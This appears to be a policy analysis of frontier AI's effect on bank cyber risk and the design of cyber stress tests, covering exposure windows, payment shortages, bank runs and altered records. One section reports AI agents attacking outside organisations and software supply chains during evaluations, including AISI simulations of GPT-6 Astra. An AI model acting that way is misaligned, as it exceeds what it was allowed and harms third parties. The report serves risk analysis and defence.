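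Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest difficulty level. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on one established test but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A scenario based only on the 100% score would badly overstate what an attacker could do to a bank with up-to-date software.

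Attackers also need access to a capable model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI watches higher-risk accounts more closely, so the true figure could be much lower.

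Those controls don't restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. UK Finance cites AISI evidence that such models may lag the frontier by only four to eight months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with that lag an open-weight model could match it between January and May 2027. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they no longer expect to keep these capabilities out of the wrong hands. Scenario designers could reasonably assume that criminals have the best model from about eight months earlier and that a hostile state has the best model available now.

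### How much warning a bank gets

Banks have long relied on delays between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. A researcher who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and gives it up to 90 days to prepare a fix. After the flaw becomes public, attackers have still needed time to build a working attack and adapt it to a particular bank. The ESRB calls these delays "time buffers" and argues that they have collapsed.

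When a company releases a security fix, anyone can compare the old software with the new and see roughly where the flaw was. Skilled people could always do this, but it took time. The ESRB says that current models reportedly cut the whole process to much less than a day, so a bank may be unable to test and install a fix before an attack exists.

Suppose a bank needs 14 days to test and install a fix. Counting from the day the fix comes out, its exposure to each flaw is

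exposure = installation time − time until an attack is ready

or zero if the attack comes later than the installation. If attackers need 30 days, the bank is never exposed. If they need one day, it is exposed for 13.

With 50 serious flaws a year, each leaving the bank exposed for 13 days, the total is 650 days of exposure, counting every flaw separately. Dividing by 365 gives an average of 1.8 open flaws at any time. If the flaws arrive at random, the bank has at least one open on about 83% of days, up from none before. Cutting installation to three days would reduce total exposure from 650 days to 100 and the share of exposed days to about 24%.

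Faster installation also raises the risk of the accidental outages that the ESRB expects, so frontier AI can make outages more likely even if no attacker uses it. Suppose one update in 1,000 causes an outage after two weeks of testing, compared with one in 200 after a rushed test. With 50 updates a year, the bank would go from one such outage every 20 years to one every four years.

The same arithmetic gives the number of banks an attack could reach at once. Suppose twenty banks run the same program and one finishes installing the fix each day, from day 1 to day 20. An attack ready on day 30 could reach none of them, one ready on day 10 could reach ten, and one ready on day 1 could reach 19. Losing warning time therefore leaves more banks exposed at the same time, as well as making each bank's position worse. A supervisor who looked at each bank's average installation time would miss this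 overlap.

The example assumes that the maker fixes the flaw before an attacker finds it. If an attacker finds it 20 days before the fix, the bank that takes 14 days to install fixes is exposed for 34 days, and faster installation can remove only 14 of them. For flaws like this, the bank has to rely on noticing the intruder and limiting how far the attack can spread.

### What the count of software flaws adds

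Public data give a rough check on the assumption of 50 flaws a year. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the flaws that the main US database labels critical, which are those with a severity score of nine or more out of ten. The average was about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. If 1% of critical flaws affect software that the bank runs, it would face about 37 a year at ten a day and 73 at 20 a day. The assumed 50 falls between the two, although the 1% is a guess and the latest figure covers only seven weeks.

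A higher count doesn't prove that software has become more dangerous, because people are finding existing flaws by looking harder with better tools. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of researchers. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos, and users who installed them benefited. The count also leaves out any flaw that an attacker finds and keeps secret.

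According to UK Finance, Anthropic found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to 281 projects. Each report creates work, because someone has to check it, write a fix and get the fix to every user. The ESRB expects the volume to overload the methods banks use to decide which flaws to fix first, since those methods assume that only a few are urgent.

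It is uncertain how long this will last. If old software has a limited number of serious flaws, the count should fall once AI has found most of them, and the bank in the example would go back to fewer updates. But if each new model finds kinds of flaw the last one missed, or if companies write new code faster than they check it, the count could stay high for years.

### When the attacker is an AI agent in a test

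In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside organisations during tests that asked them only to complete a cyber security evaluation. Some of the agents attacked through the software supply chain, by tampering with software that others would install. One victim was Hugging Face, from which many firms download AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports another incident, from the institute's own testing.

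AISI then checked whether GPT-6 Astra would behave this way. It used other AI models to simulate the whole environment, so no real system was at risk, and it switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, and it ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026). AISI built these scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so the rate is not an estimate of how likely an agent at a bank is to attack someone.

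The incidents change what a financial scenario should allow for, though they don't measure how well a bank's defences would hold. Most cyber scenarios start with someone who wants money or wants to do harm, and intelligence agencies can sometimes see such people preparing. An agent that leaves a test by accident gives no such warning, and it may hit a software supplier only because the supplier was useful for passing the test. But a developer that notices can stop its agents and tell the victims, so the disruption might be shorter than in a deliberate attack. The Bank of England wrote in November that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents, and it treated this as part of a growing threat to financial stability.

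### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that a tool that makes it easier for both sides to find weaknesses may therefore help attackers more. The ESRB adds that banks, unlike criminal groups, have to keep their services running, follow rules on testing changes, wait for suppliers, and maintain old systems that weren't designed with security in mind. Smaller institutions also suffer more because much of the cost of defence is the same whatever the firm's size.

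Defenders have advantages too. They have their own source code and network plans, and some had access to Mythos while criminals didn't. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, based on work with the NCSC, describes how AI can help defenders harden their systems and detect threats. The ESRB thinks attackers have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, but it expects the models to favour defence in the long run, as earlier technologies did.

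The disagreement is mostly about how fast banks can act on what AI finds. A bank that can install a fix within hours, as the NCSC now advises, avoids most of the exposure in the earlier example. If a bank has to wait two weeks, better flaw-finding tools give it a longer list of problems, which attackers can start exploiting before it fixes them. The ESRB's short-term judgement seems right for most banks in 2026, though not for large firms that have both early access to the models and the staff to act on the results.

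Data on real attacks don't settle how frontier AI changes the cyber shock. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or the misuse of real accounts. In a speech to a London banking summit, Oakes cited over 200 nationally significant incidents for 2025 and 89 for 2024. Differences in periods and definitions may explain some of the apparent fall of more than half in the year that Mythos appeared, and only the last five months of the NCSC's year came after the Mythos announcement.

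The newest figures suggest the opposite. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An attack that the press described as AI-powered also took down some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. But the rise covers only one month, and attackers do not report which tools they used, so some of it could come from victims who have started to look for signs of AI.

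None of these counts is specific to finance, and there seems to be no public count of AI-assisted attacks on financial firms. The euro area and Swedish incident figures for financial firms do not separate out attacks that used AI. A central bank that wants a probability for its scenario will have to use judgement, though it can still choose a severe but plausible shock without assigning a probability.

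### Setting the four inputs

The table gives possible settings for a severe scenario in which twenty banks run the same program.

| Input | Possible setting | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hit at once | 5 to 19 of 20 | Time-buffer argument and installation times; no test against staffed defences |
| Length of disruption | 3 days, then 10 | Past outages; AI tests stop before recovery begins |
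| State of the data | Unavailable in one run, altered in another | No public AI test measures this |
| Warning | One day, then none | ESRB's account of reported model capabilities |

The range in the first row is wide because an attack may not succeed against every exposed bank. If 19 banks are exposed and the attack works on a quarter of them, about five go down. But if they all rely on the same security product, the attack may work on none of them or on all 19. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, the IMF's Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) share this worry. They are less concerned about new types of attack than about the scale AI can give to attacks on common technology.

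The state of the data after an attack may have the largest effect, but there is the least evidence about it. If an attacker locks a bank's records at noon, the bank can restore the previous night's copy and re-enter the morning's payments. If the attacker has been altering records for 20 days before anyone notices, every copy from those 20 days is suspect. A bank that handles a million payments a day would have to check 20 million payments against other banks' records, and until it finished it could not be sure how much cash it had. The Zero Energy test ended when a model gained administrator control of the target systems. An intruder with that control could probably alter records as well as lock them, but the test did not cover this.

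Any of these settings can go out of date before a test finishes. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to under five months, according to ITPro. The Bank of England launched its latest system-wide exercise, on private markets, in December 2025 and expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027. Over those 13 to 18 months, tasks would become six to twelve times longer if their length doubled every five months. An exercise built around what one named model can do would be obsolete by the time its report came out. An exercise that assumes ten banks are down for three days with altered records would still be useful, because the banks' need for cash doesn't depend on which model caused the outage.

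## Tracing an outage to a shortage of cash

When a cyber attack stops a bank from sending payments, the banks expecting its money run short. Banks pay each other by moving money between accounts they hold at the central bank. Only the sending bank has to give an instruction, so a bank whose computers are down can keep receiving money that it cannot pass on. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) calls such a bank a "liquidity black hole".

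### Four banks, one of them down

Banks A, B, C and D each start the day with £6 billion at the central bank. A owes £10 billion to each of the others, and each of them owes A £10 billion. B, C and D also each owe £5 billion to each of the other two. On a normal day every bank pays out as much as it receives and ends with the £6 billion it started with. The four banks need only £24 billion of cash to make £90 billion of payments, because each uses the money it receives to make its own payments.

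Now suppose A cannot send. B pays out £20 billion and receives £10 billion, so its balance is

£6bn + £10bn − £20bn = −£4bn

C and D are also £4 billion short, and A's account has grown to £36 billion. Nobody has lost any money, and the system as a whole still has its £24 billion.

B cannot go below zero unless somebody lends it the money. Without a loan, the order of payments affects how much goes through. If B, C and D pay one another first, the £30 billion they owe each other goes through, and each then sends its last £6 billion to A. If they pay A first, they have nothing left for one another, and only £18 billion of the day's £90 billion goes through.

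If A's money has not arrived, B's treasurer may hold back B's own payments until it does. A late payment from B looks the same to C as a late payment from A, so C may hold back too. Economists call this liquidity hoarding, and it can stop payments between banks whose computers are working. It happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged some New York banks' communications. Research cited in *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) found that banks with technical trouble built up more cash than they wanted, while other banks kept extra cash because they did not know what they would receive.

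| Case | B, C and D each end with | A ends with | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | £6bn | £6bn | None |
| A cannot send; the others borrow what they need | −£4bn | £36bn | £30bn |
| No loans; B, C and D pay one another first | Nothing | £24bn | £42bn |
| No loans; B, C and D pay A first | Nothing | £24bn | £72bn |
| Nobody pays A | £6bn | £6bn | £60bn |
| A is down for five days; the others borrow | −£44bn | £156bn | £150bn |

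Central bank lending deals well with a one-day outage. The central bank lends B, C and D £4 billion each, £12 billion in total, and they make all their payments. When A recovers the next morning, it sends the £30 billion it owes. B receives £10 billion, repays its loan and is back to £6 billion.

A stop on payments to A avoids the shortage without any lending, because B, C and D then pay only one another. But it leaves £60 billion unpaid instead of £30 billion, and the people and firms who bank with A receive nothing. The stop also has to come before B has sent A more than £6 billion, because after that it can no longer keep B's balance above zero.

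If the outage lasts longer and the same payments are due every day, each of the three banks loses another £10 billion a day. Central banks lend against collateral, meaning assets they can keep if the borrower doesn't repay. If B has £20 billion of suitable bonds, it can borrow the £14 billion it needs by the end of the second day but not the £24 billion it needs by the end of the third. The central bank could instead lend only on the first day and stop payments to A from the second. Total lending would then stay at £12 billion however long the outage lasted, but £60 billion of payments would fail every day from the second day on.

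### The same test on the American payment network

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee ran this kind of test on every payment that banks sent in 2018 over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it. For each day, the researchers removed every payment from one of those five, left all other payments as they were, and recalculated every bank's end-of-day balance.

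A bank counted as impaired if its balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. For a bank that usually holds $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, the threshold is $8 billion. An impaired bank therefore has unusually little cash but has not necessarily run out.

On average, the outage impaired 6% of the other banks, which held 38% of bank assets. The share of assets is much larger because the biggest banks mostly pay each other. The published version of the study, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), gives 31% of the network. These results are averages over many days, but an attacker could choose a day when an outage would do more damage. Choosing busy dates using only public information raised the damage by about 11%. Choosing days when the target bank had a lot to pay raised it by about 25%, and choosing the worst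 days with full hindsight raised it by about 63%.

The researchers then let banks hoard cash by having each bank stop paying for the rest of the day once its payments had exceeded its receipts by more than they ever had in 2018. This hardly changed the number of impaired banks, but the payments that the hoarding banks withheld averaged three-quarters of America's daily GDP. The example of the four banks shows how the unpaid total can change without changing the number of impaired banks. B, C and D end the day with nothing whichever payments they make first, but the unpaid total is either £42 billion or £72 billion, depending on the order.

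In the longer version of the test, the shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth, when 37% of banks would have had negative balances. The shortfall is the amount needed to bring banks back up to their thresholds. The researchers assumed that everyone kept paying the stricken bank for five days, which seems unlikely. The four-bank example suggests that stopping those payments on the second day would prevent most of the growth, so the $1 trillion is best read as the lending needed if nobody stops them.

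Few outsiders could repeat this work. Studying such networks often requires records of individual transactions, which are not normally public, according to the economics blog Money and Banking. The calculation is simple, so a central bank that runs its country's payment system could do it for every bank on every day.

### What happened in a real attack

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) uses confidential data on a real attack that lasted several days. The target was a technology company that some American banks used to send payments. The company took its systems offline to limit the damage, so its customers lost their usual route into Fedwire. The paper does not name the company or give the dates.

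The study compared the change in payments by the company's customers with the change at other banks over the same days. For example, if customers' payments had fallen by 40% while other banks' fell by 5% because of a public holiday, this method would attribute about 35 percentage points of the fall to the attack. On the first and worst day, the customers sent 33% fewer payments than the other banks, and 46% less by value.

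The customers sent payments through Fedwire's slower, more manual routes rather than switching to another supplier. These routes required staff who had prior authorisation and could prove their identity. The customers started late each day and prioritised larger payments later in the business day. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, which raised the value they sent on the first day by 6%. The attack disrupted 0.32% of all Fedwire payments that day, compared with an estimated 0.7% if the customers had sent nothing.

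Even a partial workaround can prevent a shortage. In this example, A needs to get only 40% of its payments out. If it could still send 54% of its £30 billion, the share implied by the 46% fall, B, C and D would each receive £5.4 billion from it and end the day with £1.4 billion instead of being £4 billion short. Eisenbach and colleagues assumed that the attacked bank sends nothing for a whole day, which looks too severe for an attack like this one.

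The shortage reached other banks. Kotidis and Schreft found that a 1% rise in the share of a bank's incoming money that normally came from the supplier's customers was associated with a 0.7% fall in the payments the bank received from them on the first day. Smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest used their own reserves. The affected banks then sent more payments than usual in the evenings, which helped prevent a large drop in their outgoing payments.

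This is the best evidence that the first steps in the chain are real. It is weaker evidence of how severe an outage could be, because the biggest banks usually send their payments directly to Fedwire and did not rely on the supplier. A failure at one of them would disrupt a much larger share of payments from the start. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (2025), the published version, adds that large banks coped better and confirms that continuity plans cut the effect by more than half.

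### When depositors and lenders leave

Customers of bank B who learn that hackers have shut bank A may wonder whether their bank is next. They then have a reason to move their money out while they still can, even if they think B is solvent. Customers of A cannot move their money if its payments are down, and Eisenbach and colleagues note that this may weaken the incentive to run on the attacked bank. The withdrawals could therefore fall mainly on banks that still work.

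If B's customers move £3 billion to C on the day of the outage, B is £7 billion short and C only £1 billion, so the three banks' total shortfall stays at £12 billion. If the customers instead move the money to a fund that keeps its cash at the central bank, C gains nothing and the total rises to £15 billion. Lenders who refuse to renew overnight loans to B have the same effect as depositors who leave.

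Duffie and Younger tested whether twelve large American financial institutions could survive a run of this kind. They looked at $2.8 trillion of wholesale deposits (those from companies, funds and other institutions) in the third quarter of 2018. In their milder scenario, 20% of the money left on the first day and 50% within 30 business days; in the severe one, the figures were 30% and 75%. The liquidity rule for large banks implied that the average one would lose only about 24% in 30 days.

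The twelve institutions had enough cash and easily sold bonds to cover 78% of these deposits. Banks that look after securities for investors could cover only about 50%. A typical large bank could meet withdrawals in the milder run. It fell moderately short in the severe one, but Duffie and Younger expected it to borrow against its bonds or turn to the Federal Reserve.

Cash would be tighter on the first day than the 78% suggests. The banks' deposits at the Federal Reserve, the only asset they could use immediately without borrowing, covered about 25% of their wholesale deposits. A 30% outflow at all twelve banks would leave them about $140 billion short that day. Duffie and Younger also assume that their typical bank can sell $100 billion of Treasuries a day without lowering the price. That is reasonable for one bank, but the twelve together held roughly $690 billion of Treasuries, and the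 whole market traded several hundred billion dollars' worth a day. If all twelve sold at once, the price would probably fall, as in a fire sale.

The assumed outflows are guesses, as Duffie and Younger stress. For comparison, they cite the run on American money market funds after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, when institutions withdrew more than 10% a day at the peak. Most of that money left funds with no significant exposure to Lehman, which somewhat supports the idea that customers would run from banks that had not been hacked.

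More recently, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in 2023, which shows how quickly money can leave a bank that customers distrust. Axios' *Here's how to prevent the next bank run* (2024) quotes six Harvard professors who blame uninsured deposits, technology and social media for faster and more violent runs. But Silicon Valley Bank's customers could reach their money and had financial reasons to leave. Neither AI nor fraud caused the collapse, according to PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack*. The case therefore doesn't show that a hack would make customers distrust a bank, although false news or automated treasury tools could add to the danger.

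An authority could use payment records to watch a run develop. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner traced the March 2023 runs with transaction data that cover all US banks and are available within the day. During an outage the same data would be harder to interpret, because a fall in a bank's incoming payments could come from nervous customers or from a computer failure at another bank.

### What central bank lending can do

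Lending works best when cash is delayed rather than lost. According to Duffie and Younger, a software failure in 1985 left the Bank of New York unable to deliver large quantities of securities it had promised, and the Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion.

The 2023 ransomware attack on the American brokerage owned by the Chinese bank ICBC caused a similar problem by disrupting settlement, the exchange of an asset for cash. A broker often depends on one trade to pay for another. If it buys $1 billion of bonds in the morning and cannot deliver them to its own buyer in the afternoon, it has to find $1 billion overnight. The attack disrupted more than $9 billion of trades, but that figure doesn't measure how much anyone borrowed or lost as a result.

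A broker also has less access to emergency loans than a bank. Duffie and Younger explain that American law bars the Federal Reserve from giving emergency funding to an individual securities dealer, though it can set up a programme for many dealers in an industry-wide crisis. The law also strongly limits how much funding a large dealer can get from a bank in the same group. A test that assumes every firm can borrow from the central bank would miss these limits.

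Banks that can borrow may delay doing so because they have to provide collateral and pay interest, and they fear that others will take the loan as a sign of weakness. In the four-bank example, B might hold back payments until late afternoon to avoid asking for £4 billion, which would pass the shortage on to C and D. An early public offer to lend to any bank affected by A's outage would reduce that risk, because a borrower could point to the outage as its reason for borrowing.

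### When the records are wrong

Everything so far concerns a loss of availability, which means that a bank can't use its systems or data. When A's computers come back, A looks up what it owes and pays. If an attacker has altered the data, the data has lost integrity, and A can't trust it even if the computers are running.

The central bank keeps its own record of A's account, so everyone can agree that A has £36 billion there, but A does not know whom to pay. Lending to A would not help, because it already has more cash than it needs. Paying from records that may be wrong would be risky, because Fedwire payments are final and A would have to persuade anyone it had paid by mistake to return the money. Eisenbach and colleagues think a bank in this position would probably stop paying and rebuild its records.

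A payment from A to B is easier to rebuild than a transfer between two of A's customers, because the payment also appears in B's books and at the central bank. The transfer may appear only in A's books, so if those are wrong, A has to rely on old copies or on what the customers say. Sheltered Harbor, an American industry scheme that stores copies of account data, covered about 70% of deposit accounts in 2019. But only copies made before the attacker's changes would help, and Eisenbach and colleagues cite a finding that financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach.

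While A checks its books, the central bank can keep lending to B, C and D. The danger is that delayed payments become losses. Suppose B has £5 billion of shareholders' equity and A owes £10 billion to B itself rather than to B's customers. If A's rebuilt records support only £4 billion of the debt and B cannot prove the rest, B loses £6 billion and is insolvent. Another loan would let B pay today's bills but would not replace the £6 billion. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that if the missing payments in their one-day test became losses, the worst-hit 5% of impaired banks would lose at least 37% of their tier-1 capital, a bank's main buffer against losses.

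Eisenbach and colleagues also suggest a bank holiday, which closes banks while they repair their systems, and temporary relief from liquidity rules. Officials could, they suggest, identify the affected banks or certify that others are sound. Certification could calm depositors, but officials would need to be sure that an intruder isn't still hidden in a bank's systems. If they certified a bank and later had to withdraw the certification, people would have less reason to trust the others.

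### When more than one bank is down

The four-bank example and the main American test both assume that one bank fails while the rest work normally. Frontier AI makes that assumption harder to defend, because an attack on shared software or a shared supplier could stop several banks at once. Aldasoro and colleagues add that disruptions in payment and trading systems can be hard to detect and undo.

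The table shows what happens when more of the four banks cannot send and those that still can pay everything they owe.

| Banks that cannot send | Shortage at each other bank | Total shortage | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £4bn | £12bn | £30bn |
| A and B | £9bn | £18bn | £50bn |
| A, B and C | £14bn | £14bn | £70bn |
| All four | None | None | £90bn |

As more banks go down, the total shortage of cash rises and then falls. When all four are down, none needs to borrow, because none is paying anyone. The worst outage would therefore look harmless in a test that measured only the demand for cash, so the test needs to report unpaid payments as well. As the outage spreads, the priority shifts from central bank lending toward restoring some way to pay.

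Eisenbach and colleagues also tested the failure of one shared supplier, whose customers included several large and medium-sized banks. It impaired 60% of bank assets on average. That figure appears to include the supplier's own customers, whereas the 38% from the main test excludes the attacked bank, so comparing them overstates how much more damage the supplier's failure did. They then searched for groups of small banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose joint failure would impair one of the five most active banks. They found such a group on 23 of 250 days, or on 180 days when they included the American branches of foreign banks.

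The workarounds that limited the real attack might also fail in a wider one. Manual payments were enough when the supplier's customers accounted for 0.7% of Fedwire payments, but nobody has shown that they would be enough if several of the largest banks needed them on the same morning. Banks might also behave differently than in the hoarding test, where a bank reacts only when its own cash runs low. After an attack through common software, every bank that runs the software would have a reason to shut down its systems as a precaution, which could stop more payments than the attack itself.

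An attacker could also hit market infrastructure, the shared systems that carry out payments, clearing and settlement. Some of these systems net payments, offsetting what banks owe each other and collecting only the difference. If the four banks netted everything at the end of a normal day, they would need no cash. CHIPS, an American payment system that works this way, handled about $1.7 trillion a day in 2018. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that if CHIPS stopped and banks sent its payments through Fedwire instead, the extra payments would average about three times the banks' reserves.

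Duffie and Younger proposed an emergency payment node for when lending is not enough. This would be a bank that stays closed until a crisis, then carries payments between a fixed group of banks, dealers and funds. It would hold only deposits at the Federal Reserve. It would be a smaller target than an ordinary bank, but it would be expensive to keep ready. Regular tests might let malicious software in, and depositors might speed up the run by moving their money into it. Duffie and Younger would discourage such transfers by paying no interest and limiting opening balances.

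## Running a cyber stress test

The stress tests that central banks introduced after the 2008 crisis mostly estimate how much a bank would lose in a deep recession and whether its shareholders' funds would cover the loss. Oakes, who sits on the FPC, recalled in her London speech that the committee's early work revolved around the resilience of banks, including regular stress tests of their capital. In a cyber stress test, the authority instead assumes that an attack has already succeeded and focuses mostly on time, working out how long a service would be down, whom the outage would hurt and how soon the firms could restore the service.

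A controlled attack starts earlier, with hired specialists trying to break into a firm's live systems using the methods of real criminals or spies, without most of the firm's staff knowing. Britain's scheme is CBEST, and EU law requires similar "threat-led penetration tests" at important firms. These exercises show whether an intruder could get in and whether anyone would notice. The specialists stop before they do any damage, so the exercises don't show how a bank would cope with three days without its payment software.

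| Exercise | What people do | What it can measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled attack | Specialists try to break into live systems | Whether defences hold and staff notice | CBEST |
| Desk exercise | Firms work through a scenario on paper | Decisions, and conflicts between firms' plans | Bank of England cyber stress tests |
| Live recovery | Engineers restore or rebuild real systems | Hours needed to recover | Part of the ECB's 2024 test |
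| Industry simulation | Many firms act out one incident together | Communication and coordination | British cloud exercise, October 2026 |

### Choosing the service and the tolerance

The authority first picks a service that the economy cannot do without for long. A narrow choice, such as one payment scheme, gives clear measurements but misses some of the knock-on effects that a broader one would pick up. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes how the Bank has widened its tests. In 2022 the Bank asked firms that provide or use a British retail payment scheme to model an attack that corrupted data. In 2024 it moved on to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another, and it plans to go beyond payments and settlement.

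The next step is to set an impact tolerance for that service. In 2021 the FPC set one for payments, which firms should be able to complete by the end of the day they are due. This deadline is easy to understand and gives every firm the same target. It works less well when an attacker has altered the records, because a bank that hurries to meet it may pay the wrong people. The FPC revised its tolerance after the 2022 test. An authority could also set a second limit, on accuracy, so that a bank resumes payments only when its records agree with those of the banks it pays.

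Firms in the 2022 test had planned other ways to deliver payments, but the Bank stressed that they could also reduce the harm from missing payments while the service was still down, for example by giving credit. If a worker's wages do not arrive on Friday when they are due, her bank can let her overdraw until Monday so that she can still buy food.

Every firm can stay within its own tolerance for disruption while the system as a whole is badly disrupted. Suppose twenty banks each send 5% of a country's large payments, and each has decided that it can tolerate a 24-hour outage. If one bank is down for a day, up to 5% of the payments are not sent. If six are down on the same day, 30% are not sent, even though each bank is within its own limit. That would breach a system-wide rule that no more than 10% of the day's payments may be unpaid at midnight.

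The ESRB has promoted such tolerances since 2023, under the name systemic impact tolerance objectives. Under its method, authorities write a severe but plausible cyber scenario, ask how the system would respond and recover, and compare the disruption with the level at which it would threaten financial stability. That level is hard to choose because nobody has seen a large modern economy go without 30% of its payments for a day. The 10% in the example is therefore a guess, and real tolerances also depend heavily on judgement.

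### Writing the scenario

The ESRB published three attack scenarios in July 2026 to illustrate the danger of frontier AI, but did not assign them probabilities. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models against small and medium-sized banks, non-bank financial firms and crypto companies, which have weaker defences and assets that are easy to steal. Only one bank fails, but customers of smaller banks move their deposits to larger ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which prompts further withdrawals.

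A test of this scenario has to run for months, because a bank would look fine over five days, the usual sort of horizon for an outage. If a bank with £10 billion of deposits loses 2% of them each month, it loses less than £50 million in any one week but has about £7.8 billion left after a year.

In the second story, the intelligence services of a few powerful states break into most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months, and stay to steal information. Payments keep working, so a test that counted hours of lost service would miss the intrusion. A better test would be a controlled attack that measures how many days pass before anyone notices. The authorities would have to include themselves as targets. In the ESRB's version, the ECB and several national central banks see more attacks than usual but remain convinced that nobody has got in.

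The third story suits a stress test best. A hostile state obtains a frontier model and breaks into the EU's market infrastructure, including its payment and settlement systems. Western intelligence knows the state has the model but expects attacks on the defence industry, energy and water. When the state fears discovery, it attacks early, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals can join in.

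The ESRB does not say how long outages last or how many firms lose service, and a test needs both. The table supplies them for an invented country with twenty banks, and all its figures are illustrative. It also adds the altered records to the ESRB's scenario so that participants have to deal with suspect backups.

| Hour | Event | Firms and services hit | Decision for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
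| 20 days before | Intruders start altering payment records | None that anyone can see | None; they learn of it at hour 30 |
| 0 | The large-payment system stops at both its sites | 20 banks cannot make large payments | Which payments go first by manual routes? |
| 3 | Securities settlement stops | 20 banks and 40 funds cannot exchange bonds for cash | Who lends to whom, and against what? |
| 4 | False reports claim that two healthy banks have lost customers' savings | Withdrawals rise at 2 banks | Who replies, and with what proof? |
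| 24 | Criminals attack with the leaked model | 6 banks lose online banking and cards | Should others disconnect from the six? |
| 30 | The payment operator finds the altered records | The operator's recent backups are suspect | Restart quickly, or rebuild? |
| 72 | The large-payment system reopens | 20 banks have a backlog | In what order do they clear it? |

The organisers can send firms this table weeks ahead or reveal it row by row on the day. With notice, a bank can collect payment records, question its suppliers and work out which payments would fail, so its figures will be better. Firms had to prepare in this way for the Bank of England's 2024 test, modelling the disruption and supplying data before they discussed their responses in workshops. But notice also lets a bank put its best people in the room with answers ready. Revealing the table on the day tests whether the manager on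 duty overnight knows how to disconnect a system and has permission to do it.

The two can be combined. Firms could prepare their payment data in advance without knowing what will happen to it, and the organisers could then release the events hour by hour. For the ESRB's third story, they might send a misleading warning about power stations the week before, because a bank that copes when the warning is accurate may still fail when it is misleading.

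### What frontier AI changes in the design

A few years ago, a cyber scenario could reasonably involve one firm and give its staff days to respond. The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury said in May 2026 that frontier models can already do more than a skilled practitioner, and at greater speed and scale. A scenario now needs to involve several firms at once and should allow for an attack that moves faster than a firm's approval process.

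A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes recent incidents the law firm has seen, in which AI agents collect passwords and access keys from a firm's files and try them across many systems in parallel. The attacked firm has to replace these credentials faster than the agents can use them. It may have to cut off accounts or take whole systems offline, which can push a service past its impact tolerance even if the attacker never touches that service. A scenario that specifies the outage in advance leaves out this decision, so it would be better to simulate an intruder and let the firm choose how much to switch off.

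Suppose a bank suspects an intruder in its payment software. It will lose six hours of payments if it shuts the software down, or 72 hours if it keeps running and there is an intruder. To minimize the expected loss of hours, it should shut down whenever it thinks the chance of an intruder is above one in twelve (6 divided by 72). But a manager who thinks the alarm is probably false, and who will have to explain the six-hour outage to a supervisor, may well wait. A stress test is a good way to find out what managers would do, because no real payments are lost.

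Defenders also use AI, and they can lose access to it. The ESRB reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had suspended access to its latest models, citing American export controls. A bank that relies on such a model to find intruders should run part of the exercise without it. Firms also use AI tools to investigate attacks, and A&O Shearman warns that mistakes in the tools' output can end up in risk assessments and reports to regulators. Test organisers could plant a mistake, such as a summary that wrongly clears an infected system, and see whether anyone checks the output.

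### Collecting answers, and checking them

A desk exercise is cheap and safe, and it can cover situations that nobody would create on purpose. Its weakness is that firms assess themselves. KPMG (2026) found that more than nine in ten banking executives thought they could withstand a large AI disruption, while around half had run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG sells advice to banks and so has an interest in this finding, but a supervisor would still be unwise to accept a bank's claim that it can recover in ten hours if the bank has never tried to.

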